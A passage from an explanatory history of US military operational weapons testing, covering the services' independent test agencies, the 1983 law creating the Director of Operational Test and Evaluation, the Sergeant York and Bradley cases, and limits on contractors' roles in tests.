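The Navy already had its Operational Test and Evaluation Force, but the other services had to create new test organizations, which took longer than the four and a half months Packard had allowed.

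| Service | Test agency | Start | Reported to | Approximate size | Relied on others for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | Operational Test and Evaluation Force | Before the panel's study | Chief of Naval Operations | 1,400 | Test ranges, instruments and most forces |
| Army | Operational Test and Evaluation Agency | Ordered in September 1972 | Chief of Staff, at first through a staff office | 250 | Troops to carry out the tests |
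| Air Force | Air Force Test and Evaluation Center | January 1974 | Chief of Staff | 200 | Test teams and money |
| Marine Corps | None in 1970; a separate agency came later | After the panel's study | Commandant | No dedicated staff in 1970 | Fleet units and the other services' tests |

The Army had already tried to separate testers from developers in 1962, when it took testing away from the technical branches that developed its equipment and gave it to a new Test and Evaluation Command. But it put that command inside the Army Materiel Command, which also took over the technical branches. A 1966 Army study found that the developer was now evaluating its own product. The Army kept the arrangement, arguing that the testers' integrity protected their independence.

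The Army first responded to the panel by having the developer's test command run a more realistic test. This didn't satisfy the Pentagon, according to *Army Test and Evaluation Revisited*, a 1974 Army War College study by Cannon, Crittenden and Woods. The Army then created a separate agency, which planned and evaluated the operational tests of 51 major or otherwise important systems. Another command handled about 160 lesser ones. For a field test, the agency sent five people to guide troops borrowed from an ordinary unit. The developer's test command still had more than 14,000 people, over 50 times as many as the new agency.

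Cannon and colleagues thought the Army had put too much weight on where its testers sat in the organization. They read the Pentagon's policy as requiring reports to go to the Chief of Staff, but not requiring the testers to work directly under him. They also found a "spirit of confrontation" between developmental and operational testers. Independence can lead to duplicated tests and arguments over territory, but the Army's earlier experience suggests that the testers' place in the organization did matter.

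Packard's wording gave the Air Force more room to delay. He had required testers to be separate from the developing command, but the panel's staff wanted them to be separate from the user too. Air Force leaders left most operational testing with the commands that would fly the aircraft and argued that this made the testers independent enough. Some headquarters officers also remembered the old Air Proving Ground Command unfavorably and looked for alternatives to creating another independent organization.

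The Air Force changed course after John McLucas became its secretary and General George Brown its chief of staff in 1973. Brown ordered his staff to plan a new agency that September, and it opened on January 1, 1974. The Air Force kept it small and didn't let it own the systems it tested, so that it wouldn't grow into another Proving Ground. The panel's staff had drawn a similar lesson from the Navy, whose testers had survived with a small fraction of the Proving Ground's resources. A small agency was easier to protect from budget cuts, but it needed more outside help. At the end of its first year, the agency was responsible for testing only 32 programs. The major commands kept the rest and supplied many of the agency's testers and much of its money.

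### The test office stays with the developers

The staff's central recommendation, a civilian-led group reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary, never took effect as written. Packard instead created a Deputy Director for Test and Evaluation within the office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, where the weak testing office of 1966 had also been. The staff had ruled out that location by name because the director oversaw weapons development.

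Packard followed much of the rest of the plan. In June 1971 he gave the job to Alfred Starbird, a retired lieutenant general. By 1974 Starbird had 15 military and 18 civilian staff, close to the number the panel's staff had suggested. Congress gave the office its own appropriation of $27 million for fiscal 1973. Starbird could demand test plans and results from the services. At each major decision he also gave his assessment directly to the Secretary of Defense, so his boss couldn't keep a bad report from the Secretary.

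Hutchison considers this office the Defense Test Agency in another form. Cannon and colleagues wrote that the department had not set up either the agency or the test group as recommended. Their view fits the record better, because both proposals depended on keeping evaluators outside the development organization.

Starbird reported to the department's chief acquisition official, who therefore had a stake in the programs Starbird judged. His direct line to the Secretary helped, but using it against his own boss took some courage, which the next deputy might lack. Hutchison doubts that Starbird or his successors felt compromised. Starbird said in 1974 that everyone involved in buying weapons now understood "what is wanted in test and evaluation", though he was describing his own office's work.

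The director was responsible for developing weapons as well as overseeing their tests. In a March 1972 letter, he assured GAO, Congress's auditor, that the services' new structure for independent operational testing was "actively functioning in the manner desired". Two of the three main services didn't yet have their independent testers. The Army wouldn't order the creation of its agency for another six months, and the Air Force wouldn't open its center for almost two years. The director may have been counting the services' temporary arrangements. Oversight of operational testing remained in his organization until Congress created an independent director for it in 1983. The old test office stayed there under a new name and oversaw only developmental testing.

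## Which failures led Congress to create an independent test director in 1983?

On June 23, 1983, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs held a hearing on how well the military tested its weapons. The committee also discussed S. 1170, a bill to create a Director of Operational Testing and Evaluation, whom the President would appoint and the Senate would confirm.

William Roth, the Delaware Republican who chaired the committee, complained that contractors' employees carried out some of the operational tests. These employees were often skilled technicians whose jobs depended on production going ahead. But Roth was bothered most that a weapon program "creates a momentum of its own", because officers and Pentagon civilians had their reputations at stake. His opening statement appears in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019), a post on a blog about defense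 buying.

Frank Conahan, who ran GAO's national security division, testified to the committee on GAO's behalf that testing had improved since the early 1970s but that many tests still weren't realistic or rigorous enough (*Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, 1983).

### Enemies that testers couldn't imitate

The military tested weapons against simulators that imitated Soviet radars, missiles and jammers. Conahan showed the senators how much of that Soviet equipment the simulators covered in 1981.

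| Type of threat | Share that US simulators could imitate |
|---|---|
| Early-warning and ground-control radars | 34 percent |
| Surface-to-air missile radars | 61 percent |
| Antiaircraft artillery radars | 60 percent |
| Radars on interceptor aircraft | 27 percent |
| Infrared systems | 50 percent |
| Ground-based jammers | 14 percent |
| Shipborne jammers | 0 percent |
| Airborne jammers | 0 percent |

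In 1981, the Army would have had no simulator for the aircraft that jammed the hypothetical radar in the earlier example. The Pentagon had not even planned simulators for some airborne jammers that had existed for years. The percentages don't show which threats were most dangerous, so the gaps may have mattered more or less than the figures suggest.

The Navy also had no test target that could fly like a supersonic, sea-skimming missile. It was about to deploy the cruiser *Ticonderoga*, whose Aegis system was meant to defend the fleet against air attack, without having shown that the ship could stop such a missile.

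The Air Force tested the B-52 bomber's new electronics on a rushed schedule and with too few simulators. The Pentagon approved this multibillion-dollar system for production in July 1979, 11 months before operational testing began. The testers had only a few of the simulators they needed, and some of those malfunctioned. The Air Force carried on because it wanted to replace the old equipment quickly and had set a one-year limit on the tests. Its test report recommended filling the gaps with computer simulations, but the test manager told GAO that the necessary simulations didn't exist. He also couldn't satisfy himself that the system would work against the threat. The Air Force deployed it anyway and planned to make any necessary changes later.

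Even an honest and independent tester would have lacked the simulators. Conahan blamed this on poor planning, organization and intelligence support, and a lack of management attention. The Pentagon replied that its policies already dealt with these problems. Conahan thought the policies hadn't worked and wanted a stronger central office to enforce them. Roth pointed out that the head of the existing test office didn't control the money for operational tests and had to go through the under secretary who bought weapons.

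### Results that didn't stop production

In other cases, the military had useful test results and went ahead despite them. In 1982, the Navy's test force evaluated the F/A-18 strike fighter as an attack aircraft, found deficiencies, including inadequate range, and recommended against approving it for service. In December the Navy recommended full production because it believed it had fixed or would fix the problems.

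The conventionally armed land-attack version of the Tomahawk cruise missile also had serious limits. The American commander in the Pacific said it needed substantial changes to be effective against most of the targets he had to attack. The manufacturer had built 44 by the end of 1982, and the Navy planned to resume production in 1985. GAO recommended that the Navy buy no more until it had shown that the missile was effective.

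Conahan said these were not isolated cases and cited the Patriot and Pershing II missiles, the M1 tank and the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun as further examples. GAO had set out to find problems, so its examples can't show how common they were. Going ahead with production after a bad test result isn't always a mistake, since engineers can sometimes fix a fault during production. But somebody has to weigh that risk, and Conahan thought officials were under enormous pressure to proceed regardless.

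Congress often lacked important information about weapons tests. Since 1973, the Pentagon had sent it the annual test summaries required by the 1971 law, called Congressional Data Sheets. GAO checked 14 of them before the hearing. The F/A-18's sheet left out the range problem that the Navy's testers had found. The Tomahawk's overstated the missile's accuracy and didn't give the number of test flights or failures. The sheet on the Bradley Fighting Vehicle omitted weaknesses in the vehicle's armor, which later became the subject of a separate fight over live-fire tests. The sheet on the Sergeant York gun left out the finding by the Army's own test agency that electronic noise could interfere with the weapon.

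### The Sergeant York gun

The Army wanted the Sergeant York, also called DIVAD, to protect troops near the front from helicopters and ground-attack aircraft. It had a crew of three, and a radar and a computer aimed its twin 40-millimeter guns. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the program started in February 1977, and the Army planned to buy 614 systems for $4.04 billion. It planned to have the first ones ready for combat in about six and a half years, compared with an average of 12 years for seven other large Army weapons.

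To save time, the Army gave two competing companies, Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics, a lot of freedom to design the gun. Officials visited each company for two days every quarter and otherwise relied on its reports. They set 12 firm requirements but let the companies trade away any of another 43 to reduce costs, and Ford gave up night vision.

The Army thought it could test less because the companies would use parts that already worked, including an existing tank chassis. It also negotiated fixed prices for the first three production orders and a warranty that made the contractor correct design faults without raising the price. As with the C-5A, officials hoped that a tough contract would let them supervise less. This time the contract did keep costs fairly stable. But the warranty covered only the technical specifications, so Ford wouldn't have had to fix a gun that met them but failed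 under realistic combat conditions.

Each company was to demonstrate its prototype for 30 days in 1980 before the Army tested it, but the prototypes were so immature that the Army had to skip the demonstrations. Both guns then showed numerous faults in the competitive tests from June to November. GAO had advised the Army to develop both further before choosing, but the Army picked Ford and signed a contract in May 1981. Production orders were due on fixed dates regardless of how the gun performed.

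That November the Army began a check test to see whether Ford had corrected the faults. The test didn't show that it had corrected all of them, but Army and Pentagon officials supported the first production order, for 50 guns, in May 1982. According to GAO's *Production Of Some Major Weapon Systems Began With Only Limited Operational Test* (1985), the Pentagon's Inspector General later testified that the Army didn't release the complete operational test results until after that decision. The Inspector General also criticized the Army for analyzing the developmental tests selectively and making overly optimistic assumptions.

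The Army then tried three times to start a seven-month test of the gun's reliability and durability, after which its test agencies concluded that the prototype wasn't fit to test. Pentagon officials replied that the prototype had been through two and a half years of constant testing and lacked features of the production model. Connor (1984), another GAO official, told Roth's committee that Ford and the Army's project manager ran a smaller test together instead. He also described a test in which the gun was supposed to fire 15,000 rounds and travel 4,000 miles. It fired about 3,600 rounds and broke down so often that it traveled less than 300 miles. GAO recommended a formal assessment before the next order, but the Pentagon declined and the Army ordered another 96 guns.

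Ford delivered the first production gun in March 1984, about five months late. The company tested it against 26 contract specifications and judged that it met 18. By late September, the Army's project office hadn't finished evaluating Ford's assessment.

The under secretary for research and engineering, who was in charge of developing weapons, refused to allow a third order without a realistic test. In July 1984 the Army tested three guns for five days at Fort Bliss, Texas. Ford handled maintenance, repairs and some of the data processing. The crews hit moving targets, but the guns had trouble keeping up with M60 tanks and weren't reliable enough. The test was too small and too unrealistic to settle much, and Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger put off further production until he had better results.

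### The same data, different verdicts

The Army retested the gun against its specifications from December 1984 to May 1985, and the gun met 141 of 163. One failure was in the power and actuation system, which averaged 36 hours between breakdowns instead of the required 260.

An operational test from April to June was the first attempt to see how the Sergeant York gun performed in realistic combat. The Army wanted forces defended by the gun to lose 27 to 36 percent fewer vehicles to air attack than forces defended by its older gun, the Vulcan.

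There were only 51 valid trials, each half an hour long. One Army test center thought this was too few, so it gave more weight to the 1,200 or more chances that crews had to engage an aircraft, and concluded that the gun was ineffective. (Chances within the same trial have a lot in common, so this sample was less informative than its size suggests.) The Army's independent test agency left out trials in which it judged that the aircraft posed no threat. It concluded that the gun met the Army's criterion but was available at most 64 percent of the time, short of the required 90 percent. On August 22 the Army took the official position that the gun was significantly better than the Vulcan but still had some shortcomings.

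The findings became more favorable as they moved up through the Army. Pentagon officials told GAO that the first evaluation was only a quick look and that the later ones had better data, which may explain part of the change.

The newly created Director's office reviewed the same data and found the gun ineffective and unsuitable. Helicopters could attack from beyond its range, and it shot down too few of them. The Army agreed that the gun couldn't deal with distant hovering helicopters, but it judged the gun against the Vulcan. The Director's office asked whether the gun could protect the troops, a test it could fail even if it outperformed the Vulcan.

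Weinberger accepted the Director's evaluation and canceled the program on August 27, 1985, after Ford had delivered 64 guns. The government had spent about $1.8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Shooting Down a Loser*. The Director may not deserve all the credit, because Time magazine reported that Congress had made further funding depend on Weinberger certifying that the gun met its contract's specifications. The gun had failed 22 of them, so it would have been hard for him to certify it honestly.

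Some of the best-known stories about the gun are doubtful. We Are The Mighty's popular retelling, *M247 tank attacked more toilets than jets*, describes a demonstration at which the gun swung toward the spectators, several of whom were hurt as they scrambled away. Christian Science Monitor's editorial *Scrapping the York gun* includes a joke about the gun threatening latrines more than aircraft. GAO's detailed accounts of the tests include neither incident.

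Representative Denny Smith, an Oregon Republican, accused the Army of faking some results, including in tests where target drones carried radar reflectors, according to Defense Media Network. The accusation is unproven, and using reflectors isn't necessarily cheating, because they can make a small drone look like a full-size aircraft on radar.

### How the bill became law

The Sergeant York's worst results came too late to influence the 1983 vote, although the Army had abandoned the reliability test by then. The campaign for a new test director grew out of a wider argument about what weapons to buy. In the early 1980s, Senator Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Representative William Whitehurst, a Republican, founded the Congressional Military Reform Caucus, which favored simpler and cheaper weapons.

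Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, which strongly favors an independent test office, describes a caucus looking for a useful reform that could pass. Meanwhile, Pentagon insiders were giving reporters evidence of failed weapon tests. Senator David Pryor, an Arkansas Democrat, sent his staff to meet some of the people behind these stories and draft a law. In *Operational Test and Evaluation*, a speech defending the office, Pryor (1995) named Roth and two other Republican senators, Nancy Kassebaum and Charles Grassley, as co-authors.

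These supporters didn't all have the same reasons. *They Only Say No*, a Washington Examiner article critical of the reformers, suggests that the cause let Democrats like Hart oppose military spending without looking weak on defense. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, supported a new office because it wanted the spending to continue. Its paper on the bill, *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* (Asman, 1983), warned that weapons of doubtful value were eroding public support for a larger defense budget.

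Pentagon leaders and defense companies opposed creating the office. The Stimson Center attributes this to a desire to control information about their weapons, but critics also worried that the office would add bureaucracy and make slow programs even slower. When the Pentagon later defended its early production decisions to GAO, it cited the urgency of the need and the cost of delay, and insisted that its own decision-makers had to judge when a risk was acceptable. These concerns have merit, because troops have to keep using the old weapon while they wait for the new one.

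Asman answered that an independent office would delay only weapons that didn't work, which was too optimistic, since testing a good weapon also takes time. GAO supported the purpose of S. 1170, but called a new director "one way to accomplish the job" and admitted that it hadn't specifically studied how the Pentagon should organize its testing. Conahan suggested that the services' test agencies might instead report directly to the Secretary of Defense, and perhaps to Congress.

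On July 14 the Senate voted 91 to 5 for Pryor's amendment, which added the new director to a defense bill, S. 675, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The margin may exaggerate how much senators liked the idea. *A Bad Idea for Testing* (1983), a hostile editorial in Aviation Week, said Senate leaders had compromised, accepting the test office "at least for the moment" so they could pass the defense budget before the August recess and save the MX missile. If that's right, some senators may have expected to drop the office later.

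Opponents tried to weaken the provision when the House and Senate negotiated the final bill, but the Stimson Center reports that they largely failed. President Ronald Reagan signed it on September 24, 1983, as part of Public Law 98-94. The Pentagon set up the office that November, but the Senate didn't confirm the first Director until April 1985. In the meantime, an Air Force general served as acting head, although Congress had intended a civilian to run the office.

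### Advocates inside the government

Contractors who tested their own weapons were only part of the reason for the 1983 law. Roth complained about them, and Ford played a large part in testing the Sergeant York. But in many of the cases GAO documented, a service's own testers had found a problem or warned that they couldn't test properly, and other officials had gone ahead anyway.

The F/A-18 is the clearest example. In 1976 the Navy's test force predicted that "the program would move ahead whether proper testing had been accomplished or not". In 1977 it warned against a major purchase before testing the aircraft on a carrier. GAO found that in March 1980 the testers told the head of the Navy that the aircraft was still too immature for a valid assessment. The Secretary of Defense approved 25 aircraft the next month, and full production of the fighter version in June 1981, before any operational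 test at sea.

The Pentagon said that developmental tests had been encouraging and that the attack version had spent eight days on a carrier before the 1983 decision to put that version into full production. The F/A-18 flew from carriers for more than three decades, so the decision to build it may well have been right. The Navy's testers had been describing the risks for years, so the contractor can't be blamed for hiding them.

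HARM, a missile for attacking enemy radars, had a similar history. In 1980 Congress would release production money only if the Secretary of Defense certified that test results showed the missile was ready. The Secretary did so in December, although the Navy's operational testers had done little more than watch developmental firings. Thirteen of those 18 firings had succeeded, a reasonable sign of progress, but they were not the realistic test that the Pentagon's own policy called for.

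The services also controlled what Congress read about their tests. GAO examined another eight Data Sheets from early 1984 and found omissions or misleading descriptions in all of them. The Air Force's sheet on its air-launched cruise missile described some flights as partial successes although the missiles had crashed. In the Navy and Air Force, most of the problems were already in the first drafts, which the independent test agencies had written. GAO thought vague instructions might be partly responsible, so the omissions weren't necessarily attempts to deceive. But they suggest that separating testers from developers wasn't enough to get complete results to Congress.

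By the end, the Army may have been more committed to the Sergeant York than Ford, its contractor. Five days before the cancellation, senior Army officials told Weinberger that canceling the gun abruptly would be unwise and uneconomic, according to Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986). Ford appears to have been losing money on the gun. After Ford and the government settled their accounts, Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Ford Sign Settlement on Sgt. York Program* (1989) concluded that Weinberger had apparently done Ford a favor by canceling it.

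Supporters of the 1983 law understood that the government was part of the problem. Pryor said the law would stop "the students" from writing, monitoring and grading their own exam. Asman quotes a congressional staffer who made nearly the same comparison that summer, with the Defense Department as the student.

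## What powers does the Director have, and what can the office not do?

The Pentagon opened the Director's office in November 1983 but had no Director for more than 17 months. In April 1984, while the post was vacant, the Department of Defense's directive *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (1984) set out the Director's duties. By October, Congress was impatient with the delay. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 98-525* (1984) authorized $59 million for the Pentagon's older test office but let it spend no more than $20 million until the Senate had confirmed a Director and the Secretary of Defense had set up the new organization.

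President Reagan announced his choice, John "Jack" Krings, the following February. According to Reagan's *Nomination of John E. Krings* (1985), Krings had worked for McDonnell Aircraft since 1956, including 24 years as a test pilot. The U.S. Senate set aside four hours for debate on April 16, according to its *Executive Calendar* (1985). Voteview's *99th Congress > Senate > Vote 30* (1985) records that the Senate confirmed him that day by 73 to 18.

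The law required a civilian fit for the job but didn't exclude people from weapons companies. Krings understood flight testing, but he came from a firm that sold aircraft to the services whose tests he would oversee. His office's harsh verdict on the Sergeant York four months later suggests he was willing to criticize a weapon, although Ford, not his former employer, had made that one.

### What the law gives the Director

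Most of the Director's main powers date from U.S. Congress' *Public Law 98-94* (1983). The current rules on the office are in section 139 of Title 10. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* sets out that section and its amendments. Section 4171, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, covers operational tests of major programs and limits the part a contractor's employees can play in them.

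| Subject | Current rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The President appoints a civilian with the Senate's consent, regardless of party | 1983 |
| Removal | The President can remove the Director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons | 1983 |
| Access to the Secretary | The Director can give views to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary without anyone's approval | 1983, reworded in 1994 |
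| Independence | The Director and staff are independent of all officials responsible for acquisition | 1983 for research and development officials, 1993 for acquisition officials |
| Records | The Director can see any Defense Department records and data needed for the job | 1983; data behind models and simulations in 2018 |
| Test plans | Nobody can start operational tests of a major program until the Director approves the plan and its funding in writing | 1983 |
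| Test articles | The Director decides how many units a major program must buy for operational testing | 1989 |
| Completed test | A major weapon program can't go beyond low-rate initial production until it finishes initial operational testing | 1986 |
| Report on the test | The Secretary and the congressional defense committees must have the Director's report before the final decision to go beyond low-rate production | 1983 |
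| Annual report | The Director reports by January 31 and gives Congress an unrestricted version if the main one is classified or controlled | 1983; unclassified version in 1994 |

The rule on access to the Secretary is weaker than it used to be. Under the 1983 law, the Director "reports directly, without intervening review or approval" to the Secretary, and in 1986 Congress added the word "personally". Congress deleted that sentence in 1993. The 1994 replacement lets the Director speak to the Secretary freely but doesn't make the Secretary the Director's immediate boss. Starbird had similar direct access to the Secretary in the 1970s while he worked for the official in charge of developing weapons. The Director has more protection than Starbird did, because the law also makes the office independent of acquisition officials.

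The Director has a broad right to see records, but only those "in the Department of Defense". A company's internal test data seems to fall outside that right unless the company has handed it over, so the Director's access may depend on how well the program office wrote its contract.

The Director normally oversees tests rather than running them. By law, the Director monitors and reviews all operational testing, coordinates tests that involve more than one service, and sends observers where useful. The services' own agencies run the tests, and they had more than 100 systems in some phase of testing in fiscal 1983, according to the new office's first annual report, *Operational Test and Evaluation Report FY 1983*.

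Congress has also kept the Director out of developmental testing, except to give advice. The Stimson Center calls this separation a fundamental reform of the original act, because contractors and other advocates of a program often influence developmental tests. The 1983 law gave the Director responsibility only for operational testing, but Congress didn't explicitly ban a role in developmental testing until 1987. The ban keeps the Director from having to judge tests that the office helped design, but it also means the Director can't order a company to look for a fault early.

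### What Congress gets to read

The first annual report shows how little the office could disclose and still follow the law. It described the tests and their limitations but left out the weapons' performance and deficiencies. Readers could learn, for example, that in the summer of 1983 the Army had an improved prototype of the Sergeant York gun for only 11 days, had only eight of the roughly 15 tracking devices it needed, and had no drones realistic enough to use as targets.

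Congress later added reporting requirements. Since 2002, the annual report has had to list waivers and departures from approved test plans, along with any concerns they raise. Since 2019, the Director has had to ask the services for comments but can publish without them if they are late. The unrestricted version goes to Congress, but section 139 doesn't require the Pentagon to release it to the public, which allowed the 2026 decision to stop releasing it.

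The latest changes came in December 2025, after cuts to the office's staff. Senators had raised those cuts with the nominee for Director, as Breaking Defense's *Senators question path ahead for culled Pentagon weapons testing office* (2025) reports. The Secretary must now request enough money for the Director to do the job. Until the end of September 2027, the Secretary must also send Congress a plan and wait 30 days before shrinking any of seven test programs, including one that assesses cyber defenses, as notes in the U.S. Code explain.

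The same act added a new duty at the top of the Director's list, to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. This may be harmless, since buying weapons that work is presumably one of those objectives. But a program manager could cite it against a Director whose tests were delaying production.

### The Bradley and the live-fire law

Operational tests don't show what an enemy hit would do to a vehicle and its crew, because nobody can fire an antitank missile at a vehicle with people inside. The Army's Bradley Fighting Vehicle, which carries infantry into battle, received final production approval in February 1980. Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer on the Secretary of Defense's staff, wanted the Army to find out what would happen if an enemy hit one. National Security Journal describes his campaign for live-fire tests on fully loaded vehicles.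 In 1984 the Army and the Air Force agreed to start a joint live-fire program.

Burton and the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory disagreed about how to test vehicles. The laboratory preferred to test components in stages, use computer models, and plan each shot to get as much information as possible. Burton wanted to fire from random angles at complete vehicles loaded as they would be in combat. Engineers can learn more from planned shots for each vehicle destroyed, but random shots give a fairer estimate of how many soldiers would die and stop the tester from choosing convenient places to aim.

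GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (February 1986) found that the first phase of the Army's tests did not realistically show the vehicle's vulnerability or likely casualties, partly because the Army had collected too little information and had set test conditions that influenced the outcome. GAO sided only partly with Burton. It wanted the next evaluation to combine live-fire tests with the Army's models, and to use enough up-to-date threat weapons to answer the questions about the vehicle.

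The second phase began in March, but the Army suspended it because of a disagreement with the Defense Department, according to another GAO report titled *Bradley Vehicle* (1986). GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) found that a controversy over aims and methods had also put the wider joint program's armor tests two years behind schedule by August 1987.

In August 1986 the House voted 277 to 123 against withholding procurement money for the Bradley until the Pentagon had finished the live-fire tests and reported the results (Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 732* (1986)). Two months later, Congress required such tests for future weapons. According to the text reprinted by the National Academies, the law applied to decisions made after May 31, 1987 to go beyond low-rate production. That was seven years too late for the Bradley's production decision.

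The law's definitions are close to what Burton had asked for. Section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires testers to load a system with all the fuel, explosives and other dangerous materials it would carry in combat, then fire at it with weapons an enemy would probably use. They must focus mainly on casualties among the system's users. The rule covers major systems with features that protect their users. A parallel rule requires tests of whether major munitions and missiles can destroy realistic targets. The tests must happen early enough for engineers to correct the design before full-rate production. In 1987 Congress extended the law to upgrades likely to change a system's survivability significantly.

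The Secretary can waive the full tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must explain how the Pentagon will evaluate the system instead. The President can suspend the law in wartime. The Secretary, not the Director, is responsible for the report to Congress on each system. The Director has had to monitor and review live-fire testing only since 1994.

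The Army decided to restow the ammunition inside the Bradley because of test results, according to GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987). GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990) lists further improvements, including more armor, liners to protect the crew from flying debris, and changes to fuel storage. The Army had already been producing the vehicle for years, so it had to modify existing Bradleys as well as new ones.

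### When a bad finding can stop a weapon

Suppose the Army buys the hypothetical air-defense radar today as a major program and wants 600 sets. It proposes an operational test with two radars, one target aircraft and no jamming. The Director can refuse to approve the plan and can require more radars. Both decisions bind the Army, because it can't hold the test without an approved plan and can't start full-rate production without a completed test. The Secretary could pressure the Director to give in, but section 4171 doesn't let the Secretary approve the plan instead. The President could remove the Director but would then have to tell Congress why.

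While the Army rewrites its plan, its own test agency does an early assessment and warns that jamming may blind the radar. The warning is not binding, and the Army can still order the first dozen sets because the restrictions in section 4171 apply only to production beyond the low-rate stage.

The realistic test then goes as badly as it did for the conscripts in 1970. The Director reports that the test was adequate and that the radar is neither effective nor suitable. The Army can't order the other 588 sets until this report reaches the Secretary and the congressional committees, but the report doesn't have to be favorable. The law sets no waiting period after that, so the official in charge could place the order the same afternoon, perhaps with a comment from the Secretary that a fix is on the way.

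The law is less clear about what happens if the Director judges a test inadequate. It requires the Army to complete its initial operational test and separately requires the Director's opinion on whether the testing was adequate, but it doesn't specify whether an inadequate test counts as completed. A Director who wants jamming in the test should therefore insist on it at the planning stage, when refusing to approve the plan has legal force.

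The law would also let the Army send its first dozen radars to a war before the test. Since 2006, the Director has had to report as soon as practicable after such a decision, but commanders don't have to wait for the report.

Where the Director can only inform, someone else has to act. The Secretary can cancel the radar, as Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, or Congress can withhold the money. But members who know about a problem may still prefer to keep buying the weapon, as the House's vote on the Bradley showed.

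### Programs outside the strict rules

The Director can watch any operational test in the department, but can approve test plans only for major defense acquisition programs. Since 1983, the Director has been able to designate a program as part of that group even if it costs less than the threshold. The rules on test plans, test articles and the Director's report then apply to it. The separate requirement to complete an initial operational test is narrower, covering weapons that count as major systems and the parts of the missile defense system that Congress added in 2017.

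This matters more as the Pentagon buys more things by other routes. The 2025 defense act created an alternative test and evaluation pathway for new warfighting capabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. Congress also told the Director to assess three efforts in the annual report: the command and data system for homeland missile defense, a network for coordinating weapons fire, and a program to modernize encryption. If the Pentagon buys any of them through its software acquisition pathway, the Director must use the alternative test pathway. The reporting requirement assures Congress of an assessment of each effort, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to wait for that assessment before using the software.

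## What may a weapon's own contractor do in an operational test?

Ford employees repaired the Sergeant York gun during its 1984 field test and processed some of the data. Federal law would now bar them from the initial operational test of a major weapon, unless the Secretary of Defense planned for them to do the same work in combat. Even then they couldn't process the test data, because that isn't part of using a weapon in combat.

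Section 4171 of the U.S. Code sets the limits in two subsections. Subsection (d) covers the system contractor's own employees, and subsection (e) covers outside advisers and anyone who helps decide how to measure a weapon's performance.

| Subject | What the law forbids | Exception or waiver | In law since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company employees | The system contractor's employees can't be involved in conducting the initial operational test of a major weapon program | They can do work that the Secretary plans for them to do in combat; there is no waiver | 1986; exception added in 1987 |
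| Advisers | The Director can't hire anyone to advise on testing a system that they helped develop, produce or test | The Director can waive the ban in writing, and the Inspector General reviews the waiver | 1989 |
| Criteria | A contractor that helped develop, produce or test a system can't help set the criteria for collecting data, assessing performance or evaluating results | The ban doesn't apply to a contractor that only did testing for the government; there is no waiver | 1989; exception added in 1992 |

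The Director can grant a waiver without the Inspector General's prior approval by finding that "sufficient steps" have made the adviser impartial. The Inspector General assesses the waiver later in a semiannual report. The Director also had to describe each waiver in the annual report to Congress. Judging by a note in the Code, that requirement ended in December 2021, so the Inspector General's review may now be the more dependable check.

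### How Congress built the rules

Senator Roth complained in 1983 about contractors' technicians carrying out operational tests. Congress banned the practice for major programs in October 1986, with no exceptions, in the law that also created the live-fire requirements. It added the exception for combat support in December 1987, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, probably because a complete ban could make a test less realistic if the contractor's mechanics would also maintain the weapon in war.

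In November 1989, Congress moved the ban to a new section, 2399, and added the rules on advisers and criteria. Consultants had become a political issue that summer. Science Applications International Corporation was evaluating weapons for the Pentagon while helping to make some of them, including the Patriot and Stinger missiles. At a hearing in June, Roth objected that the company was supporting test assessments for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defense program, while being the program's 26th-largest contractor. The Pentagon canceled the contract after the hearing.

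The same month, GAO told Congress in *Use of Consulting Services in Defense Acquisition* (1989) that the Pentagon was using consultants even for sensitive work such as planning purchases and choosing contractors. The Navy planned to cut back. GAO's *Consulting Services* (1990) examined three weapon programs, including a fiber-optic guided missile for which the Army had committed at least $9 million to consulting services from 1984 through 1989. The auditors looked for consultants who had worked for both the government and the weapons' contractors, and for any resulting conflicts of interest.

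The 1989 law disqualifies an adviser for having worked on the system, whether or not the work affected the adviser's judgment. This is unfair to some honest advisers, but their past contracts are much easier to check than their motives.

Congress loosened the rule on criteria in 1992 for contractors that had taken part in a program "solely as a representative of" the federal government. In 1994 it changed the phrase to "solely in testing for" the federal government. The earlier wording might have covered a company that had helped the government manage a weapon's development, but the later wording seems to require that the company's only role was testing.

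Both subsections have changed little since. They appear word for word in section 2399 of the U.S. Code, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* (2019), which became section 4171 in 2022.

### A technician repairs the radar

Suppose the power supply of the hypothetical air-defense radar fails again, this time on the last night of a 72-hour test. As before, the soldiers need nine hours to get the radar working, while a technician from the manufacturer could replace the part in 20 minutes.

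If the soldiers do the repair, the radar is available for 63 of the 72 hours, or 87.5 percent. If the technician does it, availability rises to 99.5 percent. If the Army required 90 percent, as it did for the Sergeant York, the technician's repair would turn a failure into a pass without anyone altering the data.

The correct availability figure depends on how the Army plans to use technicians in a war. If it plans to send soldiers alone, the law bars the technician from taking part in the test. If it plans to station a technician with every battery, the technician can do the repair, and 99.5 percent is a fair result. The exception applies only "to the extent" of the Secretary's plan, so it matters where the technician would be. If that would normally be a headquarters three hours' drive away, the testers should count the drive as downtime, which lowers availability to about 95 percent.

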